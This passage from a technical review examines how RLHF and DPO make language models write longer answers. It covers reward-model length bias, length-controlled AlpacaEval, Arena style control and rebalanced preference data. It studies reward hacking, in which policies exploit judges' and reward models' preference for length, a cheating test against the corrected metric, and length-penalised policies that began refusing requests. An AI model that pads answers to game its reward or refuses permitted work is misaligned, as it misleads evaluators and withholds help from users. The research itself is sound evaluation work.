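The reward is 1 when an answer has exactly the target length $L$ and falls steadily as the answer gets shorter or longer. The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A WebGPT answer of either 78 or 234 tokens would therefore get 0.5, whatever its content.

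The researchers compared the resulting policies with the SFT model using AlpacaFarm, which simulates human raters by prompting several OpenAI models to choose between two answers. They also included a baseline with no further training, which samples eight answers from the SFT model and keeps the longest. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, with average length in tokens in brackets.

| Answers from | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
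|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Ordinary PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only PPO | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 comparisons, a win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so by this judge's ratings ordinary and length-only PPO performed about equally well on all three datasets. Length-only PPO replaces a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preference pairs with a one-line formula.

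On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight SFT answers won only about half of its comparisons, while the length-only policy did better with shorter answers. On WebGPT, the policy won 56% of comparisons at 118 tokens, and the longest-of-eight answers won 48% at 141. The judge's preference for longer answers therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the policy's answers must have improved in some other way, at least by the judge's standards. The Stack results don't help settle this, because the two methods had almost the same lengths and win rates there.

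Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is why a reward for length could improve content. A policy can reach the target length by repeating itself or rambling, but the SFT model would rarely write such text, so the penalty for it is large. Adding relevant detail lengthens an answer with a smaller penalty. This fits the results without the penalty, where answers to WebGPT and RLCD questions grew much longer but won only 53% and 51% of comparisons. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not measure how descriptive the answers were.

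The length-only policy also had help from the researchers, who chose target lengths they had found would make answers longer but not too long. Ordinary PPO had no such target, and its answers on WebGPT were about twice as long as the length-only policy's, with a similar win rate.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a small reward model on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. They added random noise to the input to disrupt the meaning of the text, so that the model would learn mainly coarse features such as length. PPO with this reward model made answers 33% longer than the SFT model's, compared with 34% with an ordinary reward model.

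When scored by one of the full-size reward models, the resulting answers showed about four fifths of the gain from ordinary PPO. However, a separate reward model based on GPT-J, an older open model, scored them at 0.148, below the SFT model's 0.191, while ordinary PPO reached 0.241. So ordinary PPO produced some improvement that training with the noisy reward model could not, and some reward models did not detect it. The noisy reward model may have picked up superficial features other than length, though, so it is only loosely comparable to the length-only reward.

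### Changing PPO instead of the reward model

Longer answers could also come from the way PPO optimises the reward. To test this, Singhal and colleagues kept the reward models and made four changes to PPO:

- They tripled the weight of the KL penalty. Larger increases kept training from converging.
- They subtracted points for length, using $r' = r + (1 - \mathrm{len}(y)/N)\,\sigma$. Here $N$ is roughly the SFT model's average length and $\sigma$ is a running standard deviation of the rewards, so an answer twice as long as $N$ loses one standard deviation.
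- They rescaled the rewards by subtracting a running average and dividing by the standard deviation, a common way to stabilise training.
- They dropped answers more than 24 tokens above the SFT average and replaced them with others from the same batch.

The next table gives each policy's win rate against ordinary PPO, with average length in brackets. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

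| Version of PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Ordinary | 50% (230) | 50% (257) | 50% (94) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 44% (72) |
| Rescaled rewards | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| Long answers dropped | 48% (127) | Failed | Failed |

Most of these changes shortened the answers, sometimes with little loss of quality. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards removed about 100 tokens per answer, and the judge still preferred the shorter answers about half the time. But in every run that worked, answers were longer than the SFT model's, and the reward was lower than with ordinary PPO. Length still accounted for a similar share of the reward gain.

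To find the cause, the researchers examined the reward models, measuring the correlation between length and reward across eight answers to the same prompt. It was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.67 for RLCD and 0.55 for Stack. The higher the correlation, the smaller the share of the reward gain that remained when length was held fixed. With only three datasets, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that a reward model's length bias predicts that share better than the length skew in its training data does. WebGPT had the smallest skew but also the smallest remaining share.

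A small additional experiment supports the focus on the reward model. The researchers trained a reward model to judge harmlessness, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, probably because a short refusal is often the most harmless reply. PPO with this reward model did not make answers longer, so PPO does not lengthen answers under every reward. However, the paper describes this test only briefly, and the policy's answers eventually began to look strange.

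Answers also grow longer without PPO. DPO lengthened them from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

Four changes to PPO are a limited test, since other settings might have worked better. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) searched much more widely, using Vicuna-7B and human preference data from the OpenAssistant project. They varied the KL penalty, the size of PPO's updates, limits on the reward and a length penalty, among other settings. GPT-4 was the judge and might favour length, so they compared the best scores each method achieved at a given average length.

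A stronger KL penalty kept outputs from growing too long, but it also kept the policy close to the SFT model and lowered its scores. Restricting the size of updates raised scores by about 2.5 points at a given length. The researchers found no simple rule for combining the settings.

Changing the reward model worked better. Chen and colleagues gave it two outputs, trained one to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with length, and used only the second in PPO. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the resulting policies scored higher than any policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Eight students who compared answers from policies with similar average lengths also preferred the answers from these policies. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a similar advantage for reward models trained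 to ignore irrelevant features over an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

These results show that much of the problem lies in the reward model, but PPO's settings also affect how severe it becomes. When Shen and colleagues removed the KL penalty in a summarisation task, the average summary grew from 51 tokens to 220. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries by 58% to 42%.

### What the comparison cannot separate

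Holding length fixed also excludes improvements that require longer answers. If a policy learns to add a useful explanation, its answer moves to a longer bucket, and the analysis attributes the higher reward to length. The answers may therefore have improved even when the non-length share of the gain is low.

In the sample answers that Singhal and colleagues published, some of the added length is useful and some is not. For a WebGPT question about which mixture a strong magnet can separate, the SFT model wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added a paragraph about the other options. For another question, about why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model wrote one sentence about muscle memory, while the policy wrote seven sentences, including one on medical conditions and another on treating them. The bucket analysis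 would treat the added length in both answers the same way.

Each length bucket also mixes answers to different prompts. The few SFT answers that reach 200 tokens may respond to questions that need a long explanation, whereas the policy writes 200 tokens for ordinary questions too. Comparing the two could understate or overstate what the policy learned, depending on how the reward model scores long answers to simple questions. Comparing long and short answers to the same prompt would avoid this problem.

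The win rates have a different weakness, because the simulated judge may have its own length bias. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore rely more on the reward analysis. The longest-of-eight baseline rules out a judge that simply prefers longer answers, but the judge could still favour length when the added text is fluent and relevant.

When the reward didn't rise under a length penalty, the researchers took this as further evidence of length's importance. The form of the penalty might also explain these failed runs, so they don't prove that there was nothing to learn except length. If a policy gains points for short answers regardless of quality, the easiest way to improve its score may be to write very little.

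It is also unclear how far the findings apply beyond small models. Singhal and colleagues trained larger reward models, with 13 billion parameters, that were only slightly more accurate, but they did not repeat the full analysis with them. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* notes that the evidence comes from chat models trained with RLHF, and nobody had tested whether length inflates quality scores in the same way for models that process images.

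### Results with newer models

Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether a policy can improve without writing more, though none from those years repeat the bucket analysis. The clearest test is in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* by Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), who trained two Qwen3 models, with reasoning mode off, on prompts from Arena users. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025.

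In place of PPO they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common method, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They compared ordinary GRPO with a version that reduces the reward of long answers:

$$\hat R(x,y) = R(x,y)\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\mathrm{len}(y)/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly length reduces the reward. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.33, so an answer of average length keeps about 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps about 60%. Because the formula multiplies the reward instead of subtracting from it, a poor answer gains little by being short. When they tested subtracting a length penalty, answers shortened rapidly and performance was worse at every penalty strength they tried.

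The table shows scores on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, with average length in tokens in brackets.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B, length-adjusted GRPO | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
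| Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B, length-adjusted GRPO | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

Even with a newer reward model, ordinary GRPO doubled the length of answers on Arena-Hard-Auto. The extra length was unnecessary, since the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 15.6 points with almost no change in length, compared with 13.4 points when its answers doubled. On AlpacaEval, ordinary GRPO made the smaller model worse.

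By contrast, hardly any of the reward gain on WebGPT remained at a fixed length. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues report benchmark scores rather than rewards within length buckets. Still, their result shows that policies trained with a modern reward model can improve substantially without longer answers, which was unclear from the Llama-7B experiments.

Growth in length also varies greatly between training runs that use the same reward model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with GRPO, and average length rose only from 192 to 204 tokens. They capped answers at 256 tokens during training, which left little room for growth, as with Stack. Their policy, prompts and training method also differed from those of Li and colleagues, so the cap may not be the only reason for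 the small increase. Without a tight cap, growth can continue for a long time. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports PPO runs in which answers approached the maximum length the model could generate.

Lamparth and colleagues also measured the correlation between this reward model's scores and length among answers to the same prompt. On general requests, it was 0.13, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found. Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts and answers, since an older reward model had a correlation of only 0.17 in the same test, though newer models may also have less length bias. A weak correlation doesn't guarantee short answers either, given that lengths doubled in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

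Penalising length can have side effects. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted 8 reward points per 100 tokens, average length fell to 170 tokens, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The model also expressed slightly more confidence in its answers. Training without the penalty had left TriviaQA accuracy and expressed confidence almost unchanged. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed at about 61% with or without the penalty. They suggest that the penalty discourages hedging and so encourages the model to sound confident, which reward models also tend to favour.

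In a 2025 study, Miao and colleagues retested the length penalty from Singhal and colleagues on three newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The win rate still declined late in training because the policies became overly cautious and began refusing requests. A length penalty can therefore keep answers short while training still raises the policy's reward in ways that don't improve them.

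## Win rates corrected for length

Since 2024, researchers have tried to remove the effect of length from win rates, either by estimating it statistically or by comparing answers of similar length. Most published tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date, but a major public leaderboard still uses one of the methods.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark of 805 requests. The tested model and a baseline model answer each request, and GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The baseline is also GPT-4 Turbo, so that model scores 50% by definition. AlpacaEval at first made no correction for length, because people had shown biases similar to the judge's in the data analysed. Once it became a public leaderboard, it became clear that models could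 exploit the judge's biases far more than people's.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They used logistic regression, which adds up several terms and converts the sum into a probability:

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{request}}\Big)$$

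The first term is the general strength of model $m$ relative to the baseline $b$. In the second term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference across requests, and $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so a very large difference has little more effect than a large one. The third term allows for requests that are harder or easier for the baseline, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of request $x$.

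The method first uses all the models on the leaderboard to estimate the difficulty of each request. It then fits the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the older scores. Finally, it sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over the requests to get the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose $\phi$ is 0.8 and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since $\tanh(1)$ is about 0.76, the length term is about 0.61. If the model term is 0.2 and the request term is zero, the terms add up to 0.81, which gives a raw win rate of about 69%. Without the length term, the sum is 0.2 and the win rate is about 55%. Length therefore accounts for 14 of the 19 percentage points by which the raw win rate exceeds 50%. If the answer were two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the length term would be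 only 0.77.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told several models to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. The table gives each raw win rate in per cent, with the corrected one after the arrow.

| Model | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
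| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw score could vary between 22.9% and 64.3% depending on a one-sentence instruction to be detailed or concise, but its corrected score stayed between 41.9% and 51.6%. Mixtral's corrected score barely changed. Claude 2.1's still rose five points when it was asked for detail and fell seven when it was asked for concision. Either the correction missed part of the length effect or the instructions also changed the content, for example by making the model leave out something useful.

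The corrected ranking also agreed better with human voters. Across 38 models, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the raw ranking. The improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and it is slightly surprising because Chatbot Arena did not yet correct its own rankings for length. GPT-4 Turbo may have favoured long answers more than the voters did, in which case removing the whole effect of length would bring its ranking closer to theirs.

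Proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers, mostly moved up. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A Mistral model that Snorkel had trained with DPO fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Dubois and colleagues report that the largest losses in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, and suggest that these models had exploited the benchmark's length bias. However, Guanaco-13B, which was trained on example answers without reinforcement learning, lost 12 places. It was near the bottom of the leaderboard, where a change of only half a point in its score was enough to move it that far.

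The researchers compared their method with two simpler ones. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. A length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for requests where the model wrote more than the baseline and one for requests where it wrote less.

| Measure | Points gained by cheating | Variation across length instructions | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
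|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalised | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

To test whether the corrected score could be gamed, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate fell to 3.7%, but a simple regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Dubois and colleagues then added a mild penalty on large values of the length coefficient $\phi$, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first. This lowered the predicted win rate to 12.2% and hardly changed ordinary models' scores.

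### Style control on human votes

Human votes need a similar correction if the aim is to rank models by the substance of their answers. Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to give each language model a strength coefficient $\beta$. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators added four features of style: the length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The probability that a voter prefers model A to model B becomes:

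$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \mathrm{normalise}\Big(\frac{f_k^A - f_k^B}{f_k^A + f_k^B}\Big)$$

Here $f_k^A$ is the amount of feature $k$ in model A's answer, and $\gamma_k$ is the feature's effect on the vote. Dividing by the sum expresses the difference as a proportion of the two answers' total. Before normalisation, a 20-token difference becomes 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

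Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one would win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists may be a preference for the longer answers that contain them. When LMSYS left out formatting instead, the coefficient for length rose only to 0.267, so the effect of length in these votes was not mainly due to formatting.

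The next table shows how the overall ranks of five models changed.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 11 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Two small models lost much of their apparent advantage. For GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus, controlling for formatting changed the rank more than controlling for length did. A leaderboard that corrected only for length would therefore have missed much of style's effect on the ranks of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus.

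Arena now routinely publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. A third-party listing, LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, labels the style-controlled text leaderboard as the default view in October 2026. LMArena (2025), as the site was called by then, found that the style coefficients were fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025. The coefficients do differ between uses, however. In August 2025, LMArena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the search leaderboard would default to the uncorrected ranking while the company studied how style affects votes on search answers.

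The operators have also extended the method to other influences on votes. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added features for emotional tone and emojis in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases in votes from a new source, battles that begin partway through an ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that gave the earlier answers.

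Longer answers also won more often in a separate set of human votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally shows users two answers and lets them choose one or declare a tie. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, while Claude Opus 4 rose from sixth to third.

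### Matching lengths before the comparison

Hu and colleagues argue that correcting for length after it has influenced the judge is unreliable. Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. GPT-4 wrote five sets of reference answers to the AlpacaEval requests, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. A 250-word answer is therefore compared with a reference of 200–400 words.

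The method rests on a proposed division of quality into two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

Here $Q_e$ is the quality that judge $e$ sees in answer $z$ to request $x$. The first part, desirability ($D_e$), is the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and by definition not on length. The second part, information mass ($H_e$), is the amount of information in the answer, which Hu and colleagues measured by conditional entropy. It usually grows with length, but repeating text adds no information. This fits their finding that answers repeated three times lost more often than they won.

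The division into two parts is an assumption. The experiments support it only in that win rates moved in the expected direction when the researchers changed one part and held the other roughly constant. The two parts may overlap in practice, since an extra fact adds information but can also make an answer more correct.

The researchers then compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of their human raters. GPT-4 answered under instructions to be concise, to be detailed, or to be detailed, relevant and logical. The table gives the win rates in per cent.

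| Instruction | People, ordinary references | GPT-4, raw | GPT-4, length-controlled | People, matched references | GPT-4, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long, so it is better to test it against people's choices with references matched for length. It differs from those choices by about 6, 2 and 10 points. Hu and colleagues point out that it differs by up to 24 points from people's choices between the ordinary answers, but this is not a fair test because those answers differed in length.

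AdapAlpaca comes within about one point of the human raters, but this agreement is easier to reach because GPT-4 and the raters judge the same matched comparisons, so nothing has to be predicted. Even so, the length-controlled score in the last row shows no improvement over GPT-4's ordinary answers, while people preferred the new answers 59% of the time even when the references were about as long, so the correction may have removed a real improvement.

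GPT-4 had to write the matched references to a set length, which could make them worse than its natural answers and so inflate the tested model's win rate. The length ranges are also wide enough that a 390-word answer can be compared with a 210-word one.

### How much of the gain from preference training survives

Measuring how much of a training gain is due to length requires raw and corrected scores for a model before and after preference training. The paper by Dubois and colleagues lists scores for 20 systems, including several preference-trained models but not the models those were trained from. Hu and colleagues report all the needed scores for TÜLU 2, a family of open models from 2023, using matched references as the correction. The starting models had only supervised fine-tuning, and the final ones also had DPO.

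| Size | Mean length (words) | Raw win rate | Matched win rate | Gain that survives, in points | Gain that survives, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% | 68% | 53% |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% | 79% | 56% |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% | 84% | 67% |

For the smallest model, DPO added 4.73 points to the raw win rate and 3.20 points to the matched one, so 68% of the gain remains after matching. But percentage points are a poor unit near zero, because going from 4% to 8% improves the odds more than going from 10% to 14%. All the starting models score higher against matched references, so the same number of points represents less progress there. In log-odds, the scale the Bradley–Terry model uses, between 53% and 67% of the gain remains.

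With 805 requests, chance could move each gain by a point or two, so these shares are rough. But on either scale, more than half of the improvement remained after the correction for length, even though the answers had become 39% to 45% longer. Singhal and colleagues found that only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT. That study used different models and data, and it measured the reward that training directly maximised rather than a judge's choices. Still, the TÜLU 2 results are hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training mostly teaches models to write more.

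Length correction can remove an even larger share of a gain that comes from prompting rather than training. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raised its raw AlpacaEval score by 14.3 points but its length-corrected score by only 1.6, or 11% of the raw gain.

### Whether length is part of quality

The validity of a corrected score depends on the assumption that length itself should not count. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator, an intermediate step through which the choice of model affects the judge's verdict. In their view, the model also affects the verdict directly, through the content of its answers, and the correction estimates only this direct effect.

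Like comparing rewards at a fixed length, the correction may also remove real improvements that take more words. LMSYS acknowledges this about style control, giving the example of a reasoning question where working through the steps could make an answer both longer and better. Hu and colleagues argue that length affects win rates mainly because longer answers contain more information. Their human raters rarely chose the concise answers, which partly supports this, since people are unlikely to reject answers so often just for being short.

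Correcting for length is still worthwhile, because a benchmark that compares models should not change its ranking when someone adds a sentence to the prompt. Before correction, Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had almost equal scores with ordinary prompts, but Claude 2.1 scored well above GPT-4 when only Claude was asked for detail. Some AI judges also reward filler, as Soumik's test showed.

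Scale AI's results show how a style correction can also remove credit for quality. Users were more likely to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a delay with careful thought, but allows that the cause could be something the regression omits. Models in reasoning mode respond more slowly, and controlling for loading time moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. If reasoning improved some of its answers, as it appeared to do for Claude models on harder prompts, the control may have removed credit for that improvement along with any effect of the delay. Correcting for length poses the same problem, because a regression can't separate a preference for longer answers from a preference for what the extra words convey.

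How much this matters depends on the purpose of the score. People choosing a chatbot receive its answers at their usual length, so a raw win rate from human voters is closer to what they want to know. Developers who want to know whether training improved the content need some correction. When a judge favours length partly for good reasons and partly for bad ones, the raw score tends to overstate the improvement and the corrected score tends to understate it. In Hu and colleagues' third test, the win rate among people comparing answers of matched length was 59%, between the corrected score of 49% and the raw score of 70%.

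### Models that never give short answers

Even if length should not count at all, it may be impossible to estimate from the data how much it affected the win rate. A regression can separate the effect of length from the strength of a model only if some of the model's answers are about as long as the baseline's. A model that always writes far more than the baseline violates this requirement, which statisticians call positivity. It means that each group in a comparison must have some chance of taking the values at which the comparison is made.

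Suppose a model wins 69% of the time, and every one of its answers is between two and six standard deviations longer than the baseline's. Over that range, tanh only rises from 0.96 to 1.00, so the length feature is nearly constant. A model term of 0.2 with a length coefficient of 0.61 then fits the results almost exactly as well as a model term of 0.81 with a length coefficient of zero. The two fits' predictions for the observed answers differ by at most half a percentage point, but the corrected win rate is 55% under the first fit and 69% under the second.

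More requests of the same kind would help very little. In such a case, the penalty on $\phi$ would largely determine how much of the win rate is attributed to length. Because the penalty favours a small length coefficient, wins that might be due to length would be attributed to the model itself. The penalty that protects the benchmark against cheating could therefore correct too little for length in consistently verbose models.

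Dubois and colleagues point out that the length-balanced win rate becomes unstable if a model's answers are rarely shorter than the baseline's, because a handful of verdicts then determines half of the score. Their own regression also has little data on shorter answers in that case, but it extrapolates and still produces a plausible score. A simple check would be to report how often a model's answers are close to the baseline's length, and to treat the corrected score with caution when this is rare.

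Style control estimates a single length coefficient from votes on all models, so it is less affected when one model never writes briefly. Votes on other models still provide evidence of how length affects voters. It instead assumes that length has the same effect whichever models are being compared, which could be false if one model uses its extra words to explain and another uses them to repeat itself.

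AdapAlpaca avoids some of the extrapolation by comparing a long answer with another long answer. It therefore measures how the model compares at the length it normally writes, not how well it would do if it had to be brief. The regression does not distinguish between the two, because its formula includes only the difference in length. But a model could be better than its rival at 600 words and worse at 60. The most direct way to test this is to ask the model for shorter answers and judge those, provided that it follows the instruction without leaving out anything important.

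### From an inflated score to its cause

When a model's win rate falls after a sound correction, the length of its answers was inflating the score. The correction uses only the finished answers and the judge's verdicts, so it doesn't reveal why the model writes at that length. Long example answers in supervised fine-tuning, a length skew in the preference pairs, the training objective or an instruction in the prompt could all produce the same drop.

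In the test with concise and detailed instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's raw score varied by 41 points, although its training data and parameters stayed the same. Guanaco fell in rank even though it was trained without reinforcement learning. Conversely, a model trained on heavily skewed preference pairs might show no inflation if its developer had told it to be brief, so an unchanged score would not show that the training data was unbiased.

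The TÜLU 2 comparison is between the same models before and after DPO, so something in the DPO stage made the answers longer. The greater length then raised the win rate. The preference pairs, the loss function and the training settings could each have contributed, and separating their effects would require retraining on different pairs.

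## Retraining on balanced, filtered or augmented preference pairs

If preference pairs cause length bias, changing the pairs should reduce it. Researchers have tested this by removing pairs, by limiting the difference in length between the two answers in a pair, and by adding pairs in which length doesn't predict the preferred answer. Most of these changes weaken the link between length and reward, and several make the policy's answers shorter. But the results depend heavily on the dataset, and some changes also make the reward model less accurate.

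### Length balancing

Singhal and colleagues grouped the preference pairs in WebGPT, Stack and RLCD into 10-token bins by the difference in length between the two answers. Within each bin, they removed pairs until the longer and shorter answers won equally often.

Suppose that in 100 pairs the answers differ by 20 to 29 tokens, and the longer answer wins 60 times. Balancing keeps all 40 pairs where the shorter answer wins and 40 of the 60 where the longer one wins. In another 20 pairs the answers differ by 100 to 109 tokens, and the longer answer wins 15 times. Balancing keeps five pairs where the shorter answer wins and five where the longer one does. The dataset shrinks from 120 pairs to 90, and its length-heuristic accuracy falls from 62.5% to 50%.

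The bins are necessary because the totals can be equal even when one bin is skewed. Removing 30 wins for the longer answer from the first bin alone would also leave 45 wins on each side, but the longer answer would still win 75% of the pairs with a large gap.

The researchers trained a new reward model on each balanced dataset. They also tried adding mismatched pairs, in which one answer belongs to a different prompt, and training only on pairs that an earlier reward model was unsure about. This table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, with the correlation between length and reward in brackets.

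| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
| Balanced for length | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80% (0.43) |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8% (0.67) | 59.5% (0.31) | 77.2% (0.57) |

They then ran PPO with the new reward models. The next table gives each policy's win rate against ordinary PPO, with average length in tokens in brackets.

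| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| PPO, original pairs | 50% (230) | 50% (257) | 50% (94) |
| PPO, balanced pairs | Not reported | 57% (148) | 44% (82) |
| PPO, mismatched pairs added | 49% (139) | 58% (256) | 44% (112) |
| PPO, low-confidence pairs only | 44% (141) | 44% (244) | 50% (97) |

Balancing worked best on Stack. The correlation with length vanished, and the policy's answers became shorter than the SFT model's (148 tokens against 203) while winning 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. None of the researchers' changes to PPO itself had made answers shorter than the SFT model's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack has other features that are easy for a reward model to learn. Truncation may also have raised the win rate, since ordinary PPO answers averaged about the 256-token limit and many probably stopped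 mid-sentence. But truncation can't fully explain the result, because the policy trained with mismatched pairs also wrote up to the limit and won 58%.

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left the reward model with an accuracy of 52.6%, barely better than guessing and worse than the 55.7% from always picking the longer answer. The test pairs stayed the same, so a model that ignores length was bound to lose some accuracy on them. But a drop this large suggests that the original reward model had learned little apart from length.

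Balancing can also fail to remove the bias, as it did with RLCD. Length no longer predicted the winner in the training pairs, but the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Answers still grew from 59 tokens to 82, about two thirds of the growth under ordinary PPO, and they won only 44% of comparisons. RLCD's contrasting instructions may have created other differences between the answers that correlate with length. A small group of easily learned pairs may also sustain the preference for longer answers.

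### Mismatched pairs

Adding pairs avoids the loss of data. Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which the answer that lost the original comparison is preferred to the winning answer from a different prompt. Even a poor answer to the prompt is better than a good answer to another one, so the reward model has to take the prompt into account. These pairs also slightly favor shorter answers, because losing answers tend to be shorter than winning ones. They added 25% more data in this way and saw similar patterns with 50%.

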